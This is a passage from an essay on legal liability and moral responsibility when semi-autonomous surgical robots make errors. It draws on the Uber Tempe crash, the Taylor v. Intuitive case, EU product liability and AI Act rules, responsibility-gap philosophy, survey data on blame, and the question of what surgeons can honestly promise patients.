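Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged the car's backup driver with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

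Uber previously put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that using one operator per car let it run more cars. The NTSB found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

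Vasquez's lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". A prosecutor could say the same of a dedicated monitoring assistant, but not of a bedside assistant who was suctioning blood when the clip closed, so the monitoring assistant is in more legal danger despite having the easier job.

The case would have been harder to prosecute if Vasquez's mind had wandered while her eyes were on the road. She had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. Green's *Death By Uber 4* calls the resulting loss of vigilance inevitable and criticizes the NTSB for naming her failure to monitor as the probable cause. His argument is persuasive about wandering attention but less so about a television show, because people can choose not to watch one.

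Uber's staffing decision should worry hospitals more than Vasquez's conviction. If a hospital started with a dedicated monitor and later gave the job to the bedside assistant to schedule more operations, a patient's lawyer would point out that the hospital knew about the precaution and had been able to afford it. The hospital could defend the change by showing that the robot had become reliable enough. Uber's reasons for its change concerned the ease of recording and the number of cars, not whether its software needed less monitoring.

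The hospital would also have to check that the people monitoring the robot were paying attention. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

### When a robot is defective

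In American law, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked gripper on a single robot. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every robot of that model has it. A product can also be defective because the manufacturer did not adequately warn of a danger.

The patient would probably have to blame the misplaced clip on the robot's design or warnings rather than on a manufacturing defect, since every robot of the same model would run the same software. In design cases, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. Some ask instead whether it was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. Federal law blocks most such claims against devices that passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, but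 generally not against devices the FDA cleared because they resembled an existing one.

The robot described earlier leaves one clip in 10,000 in the wrong place if a watching surgeon catches 90% of its errors. If the manufacturer assumes that rate but surgeons who are dissecting actually catch only 30%, the robot leaves seven in 10,000 in the wrong place. A court should judge the robot by how safe it is with real surgeons, because manufacturers can foresee that people will be inattentive.

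That does not always make the robot defective, since it may still be safer than surgery by hand, and perhaps nobody knows how to build a better one. The claim is much stronger if the manufacturer relied on human monitoring when it could have added an affordable safeguard, such as a pause before each cut.

The Tempe crash shows what such a safeguard might have achieved. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency, worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking commands took priority, and left Volvo's system on.

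A plaintiff could use evidence like this to prove that a safer design was possible, although Volvo's simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Uber had also programmed its software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely instead on the operator, who would have had less than a second left and could not have done much.

### Warning the surgeon and the hospital

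Manufacturers could try to protect themselves with a manual that tells surgeons to watch the robot at all times. In the Taylor case, Intuitive argued that the surgeon's negligence had caused the injury. The Washington Supreme Court held that the trial judge could let the jury consider this argument, because the surgeon had ignored specific warnings about which patients to choose.

The argument should be weaker for a general instruction to keep watching, because nobody can watch a robot continuously while dissecting, whereas a surgeon can easily follow advice to start with thin patients. The court said the defense suits cases where the manufacturer did not foresee that users would ignore its warning. Researchers have documented failures of attention since the 1940s, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that it did not foresee one.

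The main dispute in Taylor was whom Intuitive had to warn. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a drug or medical device can fulfill its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. A jury found that Intuitive had warned the surgeon adequately and decided in its favor. The Washington Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2017 and ordered a new trial because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided who could use it. The court observed that an airline needs the airplane's manual as much as its pilots do. It also held that the manufacturer is strictly liable for inadequate warnings, so the patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

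Justice Barbara Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning but thought only the hospital could sue over a failure to warn it. Lawyers who represent companies were more critical of the decision. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called it an unwarranted expansion of the state's product liability law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thought courts elsewhere were unlikely to follow it.

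The majority's rule makes good sense for robot assistants. A surgeon who learns that colleagues often miss the robot's errors while dissecting can try to be careful, but only the hospital can hire someone else to watch for them. The warning would also give the hospital an estimate of *P* in Hand's formula, and the hospital could no longer say that it had no reason to consider a monitor.

### Robots that replace and robots that assist

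In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, proposes that if a machine replaces a professional entirely, its makers and sellers should be strictly liable for the harm it causes. If it only assists a professional, he would require the patient to prove that the makers were negligent, and the professional may share the liability or bear most of it.

One of his examples is a surgeon-controlled robot that its maker advertises as able to avoid tendons. If its sensors fail and the surgeon cuts a tendon, he thinks the surgeon should not bear all the blame for a feature that did not work as promised. He would apply strict liability to software that blocks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs, because doctors cannot override it as they can software that only warns them. He argues that strict liability would push manufacturers to keep improving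 their machines and discourage them from automating too early.

The distinction is hard to apply to a robot that clips ducts beside a surgeon. The robot assists the surgeon, but it replaces the human assistant who would have held the tissue and takes over a step that surgeons normally do themselves. Manufacturers would have an incentive to call every such robot an assistant and give it a nominal stop button.

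Pasquale's example of the blocked prescription suggests that a better test is whether the professional can override the machine in practice. A surgeon can override a robot that waits for approval before cutting. But if the robot closes a clip faster than anyone can react, the surgeon cannot override it, just as the doctor cannot override the block, and Pasquale's reasoning would imply strict liability for that step. Courts have already leaned this way with cars. According to Pai and colleagues, one analysis of crashes found that users of fully autonomous vehicles bore less of the liability and that most of it fell on manufacturers and the authorities that licensed them.

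### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. A correction made the start a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), though several legal guides say "after" December 9. Robots already on the market before that date remain under the 1985 directive, and both directives will apply in parallel for about ten years, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

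A patient must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider whether the product keeps learning after its sale. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. If a software update makes the robot worse at recognizing ducts, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by saying that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

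Patients have difficulty proving that software is defective. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts will be able to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the patient has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court can presume that the product was defective until the manufacturer proves otherwise, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer of the gallbladder robot could have to hand over tests of how often the robot confused the ducts and how often surgeons noticed.

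Manufacturers will have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product was released. Finland plans to continue excluding this defense, while Germany is keeping it for most products. The defense might help with a novel software failure, but not with a defect that arises from the limits of human monitoring, because those limits are already well known.

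A patient cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, so each member state has to pass its own law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Ireland had not published a draft by December 4, five days before the deadline. A patient's rights may therefore depend for a while on the country where the operation took place. Switzerland, where the argument about the surgeon's two tasks began, is outside the EU and has its own product liability law.

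### The duty to make oversight possible

The directive covers makers and suppliers of products but not the hospitals that use them, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes duties on both. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizinrobotik*, Gries, Wernick and Tenbrock (2025) expect most AI-based medical robots to count as high-risk under the Act. A bone mill that only follows a fixed plan might not count as AI.

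Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its manufacturer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and interrupt it. A robot that could make dangerous errors too fast for anyone to stop would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, unless it required approval before acting.

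Article 26 covers whoever uses the system professionally, such as a hospital. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The proctors in Stephen Pettitt's operation had the competence but not the authority to intervene. The article doesn't require the overseer to be a second person, but a hospital that assigned oversight to a surgeon who was busy dissecting might struggle to show that it had given the surgeon the necessary support.

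Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that a regulation in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices until August 2, 2028. The AI Act gives injured patients no right to compensation. A breach could still help a patient's claim, because a court deciding whether a robot is defective under the new directive can consider whether the robot met applicable safety rules.

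The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that someone's fault in building or using AI caused an injury, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who wants a new European law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over reviving the rules. For now, a patient who blames a hospital for leaving a robot unwatched has to rely on national law.

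Italy has gone further than the EU. Since September 30, 2026, people harmed by an AI system there have been able to obtain evidence more easily, rely on a presumption about causation and claim directly from the liability insurer. Italy has also made it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk system if this endangers someone's life, and both companies and individuals can be liable. If a similar law had applied in Arizona, prosecutors might have had a case against Uber.

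### Likely claims under three staffing arrangements

The table lists the claims the patient in the gallbladder example would probably bring. Its entries are predictions, as before, and assume that the robot clipped and then cut the common bile duct, that nobody noticed in time, and that the hospital employs the assistants but not the surgeon.

| Claim against | Surgeon alone | Bedside assistant also monitors | Dedicated monitoring assistant |
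|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Fairly strong: could have checked the duct before the cut, or asked for a monitor | Weaker, unless the assistant was visibly busy | Weak, unless the surgeon saw signs of trouble or gave bad instructions |
| Hospital | Strong if a monitor would have cost less than the harm prevented | Strong if the assistant had too much to do; also liable for the assistant's negligence | Liable for the monitor's negligence, and for poor training or the lack of a stop button |
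| Assistant | None | Weak if the patient needed the other task at that moment | Strong if the monitor looked away, weak if the monitor watched and missed the error |
| Manufacturer | Strong if it relied on a busy surgeon when a safer design was available | Much the same | Somewhat weaker if a competent monitor would have caught the error |

In practice, the patient would sue several of these parties at once, and they would blame one another. Taylor first sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice and the hospital, and added Intuitive later. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) suggests standard contract terms, modeled on those used in international trade, to settle in advance who is responsible for what. Such terms could specify whether the hospital or the manufacturer must train the monitoring assistant, but they would not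 bind the patient, who did not sign them.

The hospital appears in every column, but providing a monitor changes the reason for its liability. A hospital without a monitor can argue that one would have cost too much, but a hospital that provides one is liable for the monitor's lapses, even if the law never required it to provide one. If courts treated every missed error as negligence, hospitals with reliable robots would have a legal reason not to have anyone watch them. Courts can avoid this by holding the hospital liable only when the monitor was careless, such as by using a phone, and not when an attentive monitor missed a rare error.

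A patient could sometimes have no negligence claim against anyone. This could happen if the surgeon relied on an attentive monitor, the monitor missed an error that most people would have missed, and the hospital had trained and equipped them both. The patient could then claim only against the manufacturer, and would succeed only if the robot was defective. A robot that confuses two ducts once in 1,000 operations may not be defective if surgeons confuse them more often.

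## Blaming a surgeon who had no real control

Legal liability is a poor guide to whether a surgeon did something wrong. A manufacturer may have to compensate a patient even if it wasn't careless, and a surgeon who ignores a robot throughout an operation owes no compensation if the robot happens to make no mistakes. Whether the surgeon did something wrong is a question of moral responsibility, which concerns whether other people can fairly blame the surgeon or demand an explanation.

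Ranisch and Haltaufderheide explain in *Verantwortungslose Maschinen?* (2024) that causing harm is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. A storm can break a tree, and a flawless operation can kill a patient, but nobody is to blame in either case. Philosophers usually also require that the person had some control over what happened and knew enough about what they were doing.

The surgeon in the gallbladder example meets these conditions only in part. The surgeon may have been unable to stop the robot from clipping the duct but able to check the duct before the robot cut it. It would be fair to blame the surgeon for skipping that check, but not for the robot's choice of duct.

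### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts with an ordinary machine that comes with an operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. The operator is then responsible for what the machine does when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.

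Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns which ground is hard to cross by storing pictures of the terrain it has driven over. It drives into a hole, but the technician on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer did not supply the experience that misled it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

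He also anticipated premise 5. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he writes that if such experts were available, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". As with surgical robots, this is true only if the machine's sole benefit is replacing the expert.

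Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while they work. A manufacturer could freeze a clipping robot's software before selling it and test that exact version. The engineers still could not read the robot's knowledge out of its neural network, but they could measure how often it clips the wrong duct. Matthias thinks such statistics do not settle who is responsible, because they do not rule out errors. That standard seems too strict, since doctors prescribe drugs knowing only how often they cause harm, and we still expect them to justify the prescription.

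The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that medical AI creates a responsibility gap. According to *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* (2025), he argues that doctors are accountable for choosing to use a tool they cannot fully understand, and that people's own decisions are often just as opaque, for example because of unconscious biases. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

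Tigard's argument is the moral counterpart of fault in undertaking, and both apply less well to a surgeon who did not choose the robot.

### The nearest human

People may also blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

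One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had given them misleading information and that managers had put off repairs.

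Her other main example is closer to a surgeon taking over from a robot. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They misunderstood what was happening and held the nose too high. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had begun replacing this type of sensor but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

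Elish notes that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, if the takeover fails, only the pilot can have failed. A regulator could create the same problem in surgery by approving a robot that hands control back with a two-second warning, without testing whether busy surgeons can take over in that time.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' screens had indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the software. Elish suggests that crumple zones tend to form immediately after a well-publicized accident. A surgeon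 would be especially exposed to blame if a video of the misplaced clip became public before anyone had examined the robot's software.

People can also use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse too much. Elish discusses the crash in Tempe, where the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. Uber deserved more blame than that, but Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, could have kept her eyes on the road. Whether someone is a moral crumple zone depends on how much control they had, and being the nearest person does not prove they had none.

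A monitoring assistant could become a crumple zone too. If a hospital gives a nurse a stop button, but the robot errs too fast for anyone to press it in time, the nurse shields the hospital and the manufacturer from blame but can't protect the patient. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn of the same danger for clinicians who use AI systems.

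Managers can also shift blame onto the machine. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* (2024) recounts how Stanford Medical Center distributed its first COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians were on the list to receive them, although many residents were treating COVID patients. The center's leaders apologized and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. A hospital that had left a robot unwatched might be tempted to blame the robot in the same way.

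### The iRobotSurgeon survey

The best evidence on whom the public would blame comes from Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*. Their online iRobotSurgeon survey ran throughout 2020 and collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. Each respondent read five stories in which a patient was harmed, and chose the party most responsible. The table uses the survey's levels. At Level 1 the surgeon controls the robot, at Level 2 the robot carries out a task under supervision, and at Level 3 it performs the whole operation.

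| Level | What happened | Surgeon | Manufacturer | Hospital | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major blood vessel was cut while a surgeon operated by remote control | 77% | 8% | 11% | 4% |
| 1 | A robotic telescope gave the surgeon the wrong position for a blood vessel, which was then cut | 21% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | A robot misplaced a spinal screw, although the surgeon had programmed it correctly | 24% | 63% | 10% | 3% |
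| 3 | A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the patient's pain got worse | 46% | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | A robot used its own new technique on pancreatic cancer and could not manage a complication | 33% | 37% | 23% | 7% |

Jamjoom and colleagues report some of these percentages directly, and the rest follow from their totals and test statistics. The 77% in the top row includes 9% who blamed a second surgeon who had stepped in to help. The most common view under "Other answer" was that nobody was responsible.

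In the pancreatic cancer story, Jamjoom and colleagues classify the robot as the main decision maker at every stage, yet a third of respondents blamed the surgeon. The researchers take this as support for the idea of a moral crumple zone. But the surgeon did make one decision, to refer the patient for the robot's new procedure, and some respondents may have blamed the surgeon for that, much as Tigard would.

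The hip story is even harder to interpret. The surgeon had recommended and supervised the operation, and the robot did what it was supposed to do. A respondent who blamed the surgeon may have thought that the patient should never have had the operation.

When the robot gave wrong information or misplaced the screw, most respondents blamed the manufacturer. However, the stories differ in much more than the robot's autonomy, so the survey cannot show how blame changes with autonomy alone. Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?* describes a study then under way at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, in which people judged example cases with five levels of machine autonomy. Monika Simmler, the legal scholar running it, expected people to want less punishment for the human as the machine became more autonomous.

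The sample and the response format have weaknesses too. Jamjoom and colleagues recruited people through social networks and by paying $1 per response on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Men, highly educated people and people with medical training were overrepresented, and 27 of the countries had only one response each. Respondents could choose only one party, so someone who thought the surgeon and the manufacturer equally at fault could say so only in a comment.

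None of the five stories described a surgeon doing another part of the operation while the robot worked. The survey therefore does not show whether the public would forgive a surgeon who missed the clip because they were busy with a difficult dissection.

### A robot that moves with the patient's breathing

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide imagine a case in which the surgeon has less control than in any of these stories. A robot is removing a tumor near large blood vessels. It has learned from records of earlier operations to work more precisely by moving its instruments to compensate for the patient's breathing. It decides for itself when, how far and in which direction to move. The surgeon can neither predict these movements nor correct them, and one of them injures an artery.

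This is different from a breakdown, which engineers can often trace to somebody's mistake. Here the robot's decision caused the injury, and nobody intended or controlled that decision. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide think true responsibility gaps are probably still rare. They also warn that manufacturers may talk about gaps to avoid responsibility they do have.

They do not think a ban is the answer, because the robot's precision might make some operations possible for the first time. They then reject three ways of finding someone to blame:

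- **The robot.** It pursues goals that people have set for it and lacks the freedom that responsibility requires. Punishing it would make no more sense than medieval trials of animals.
- **Individual people.** One company may build the robot, another may write its software, and a third may train it on data from many hospitals. If a bias in the data led to the injury, no one person stands out as responsible. Blaming the surgeon for standing closest would be unfair.
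- **The group.** The philosopher Sven Nyholm proposes that the robot and the people working with it share responsibility. But the robot cannot bear its share, so either the gap remains or the people bear everything. If many people share the responsibility, each may also feel that it belongs to someone else.

The case against blaming individuals is too quick. People decided to sell and use a robot that moves near arteries in ways no surgeon can stop. If they did so without good evidence that it was safe, they are to blame.

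If they had good evidence, the injury resembles a rare reaction to a well-tested drug. Patients already suffer many injuries for which nobody is to blame, so one more kind need not threaten morality. According to Horizons, Susanne Beck similarly accepts that some accidents with autonomous machines may go unpunished, as long as the law ensures that victims receive compensation.

### Taking on responsibility

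If the robot injures a patient's artery, the patient still needs someone to explain what happened and put it right. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide propose that the doctor take on this responsibility even if they had no control. Parents do something similar when they apologize for what their child has done.

The idea has a military precedent. The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a senior commander or politician could agree in advance to answer for whatever autonomous weapons do. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide think doctors are well suited to this role because their profession already commits them to the patient's welfare. Doctors are also close to any injury the robot causes, and they contribute to it by deciding on the treatment. A programmer may have influenced the robot more but is far away when the injury happens.

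To consider whether this is a duty or just a generous act, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide compare it with borrowing a friend's car whose engine fails through no fault of the borrower. The borrower deserves praise for helping to pay for the repair, but the friend cannot demand that help. A doctor's role demands more. If a doctor shrugs and walks out after the robot's error, people can fairly blame the doctor for walking out, though not for the error.

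Ranisch and Haltaufderheide limit the responsibility that doctors take on. Accepting it does not make the doctor guilty of the robot's error or legally liable for it, and the doctor cannot answer for errors unrelated to their own work. The doctor owes an explanation and help in repairing the harm, and should also apologize, try to find out what went wrong, and tell colleagues so that they can avoid the same problem. The proposal closes only some gaps in responsibility, because a patient who wants someone to bear the guilt still won't find anyone.

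The obvious objection is that this makes the surgeon a willing scapegoat. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, saying it "retains the noncausal imputation involved in scapegoating while dropping its arbitrariness". Someone who did not cause the harm still answers for it, but has agreed to do so beforehand. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide deny that their proposal makes doctors scapegoats, since it asks doctors to respond to the harm, not to accept guilt for it.

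That distinction is sound, but an angry family or a newspaper may ignore it, because many people will hear an apology as a confession. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026) reports that surgeons generally see themselves as ultimately responsible for the patient, so they may not resist the blame much. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026), one physician likewise said it would be impossible to tell a patient that the AI was at fault. Manufacturers can more easily avoid attention if surgeons always take responsibility.

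The surgeon also may not be able to give the explanation the patient deserves. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), physicians said that they remained responsible but did not control how the AI systems worked. Asking surgeons to answer for a robot is fair only if the manufacturer must give them the robot's recordings and error data and the hospital must explain its staffing. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide observe that engineers have no professional ethic as developed as that of doctors. That is a good reason to develop one, but it does not justify leaving the whole burden with the surgeon.

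### What patients expect

*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The interviewers asked about robots that would carry out some actions without the surgeon's control. Of the patients, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have such an operation. This fell to 43% if the robot controlled the instruments, and to 14% if it made decisions that could leave the patient disabled.

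All 50 expected the surgeon to be in the room, even while the robot did the work. They also described a surgeon who stays actively involved throughout, oversees the robot's decisions and steps in if necessary. Some worried that this would not be enough. One woman feared a glitch "that might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". Another doubted that a surgeon who had come to rely on the robot would know how to finish the operation.

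The patients all came from one medical center, and fewer than one in ten of those contacted took part. The interviewers also began by describing the robots' benefits, which may have made people more willing. Even so, patients elsewhere probably also care whether the surgeon is there.

With a bone mill, the surgeon can largely meet these expectations by standing beside the robot and watching it, although their attention may fade. A robot assistant creates a less obvious problem. The surgeon in the gallbladder example is present and involved throughout, but is busy with the dissection. This meets all of the patient's requests except that someone watch the robot.

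### An honest promise

A surgeon who plans to dissect while the robot places clips should not promise to watch the robot the whole time. The promise is dishonest if the surgeon knows the research on attention. A surgeon who doesn't know it may be sincere, but a manufacturer that knows the research and still advertises constant human control misleads both the surgeon and the patient.

The surgeon can still make useful promises. The table gives examples, assuming that the surgeon has planned the checks and done the training.

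| Tempting promise | More honest version |
|---|---|
| I'll watch the robot the whole time. | I'll check the duct before the robot cuts it. At other times I may be looking at my own work. |
| I can stop the robot at any moment. | I can stop it, but it closes a clip faster than I can react. |
| I'll take over if anything goes wrong. | I've practiced taking over on a simulator, but I've rarely had to do it with a patient. |
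| The robot is only a tool. | The robot does some steps by itself. If it harms you, I'll explain what happened and help put it right. |

Wu and colleagues gave patients a list of 18 topics and asked which they would need to know about before agreeing to the operation. Nearly everyone (98%) chose how the robot would be used, and 86% chose the team's experience with robotic surgery. About three-quarters wanted to know how much the robot would do by itself and how the surgeon would deal with a system failure. The list did not include who would watch the robot, or what else that person would be doing.

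Patients should hear about that too, because it affects their risk and they are unlikely to guess it. The patients in the study compared the robot to a surgeon in training, whose role they would also want to know about. A patient who learned that a trainee would place the clips would ask who was supervising, and should get an equally clear answer about who is supervising a robot.

The surgeon should also tell the patient how often the robot makes serious errors, how often surgeons fail to catch them, and how both compare with surgery by hand. If nobody has measured this with surgeons who were monitoring the robot while also operating, the surgeon should say so. *Artificial Intelligence in Head and Neck Surgical Oncology* (2026) notes that doctors may be unable to explain how an AI system reaches its recommendations. But a patient can decide sensibly without knowing how the software recognizes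 a duct, as long as they know how often it misidentifies one and whether anyone will check.

Some surgeons will object that this warning would frighten patients away from a robot that is safer than a surgeon. That could happen, so the warning should come with a comparison to manual surgery. An unwatched robot may still be the better choice if it injures fewer patients than a surgeon operating by hand. Many patients would probably accept such a robot, but they can only accept it knowingly if the surgeon tells them it will be unwatched.

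A patient's consent does not excuse everything the surgeon does afterwards. A patient who agrees that the surgeon will sometimes look away has not agreed to let the surgeon skip the promised check before the cut. Consent also does not excuse a surgeon who fails to tell the patient that the hospital has refused to provide someone to monitor. The surgeon may have had no control over the staffing, but could still have told the patient and is to blame for not doing so.
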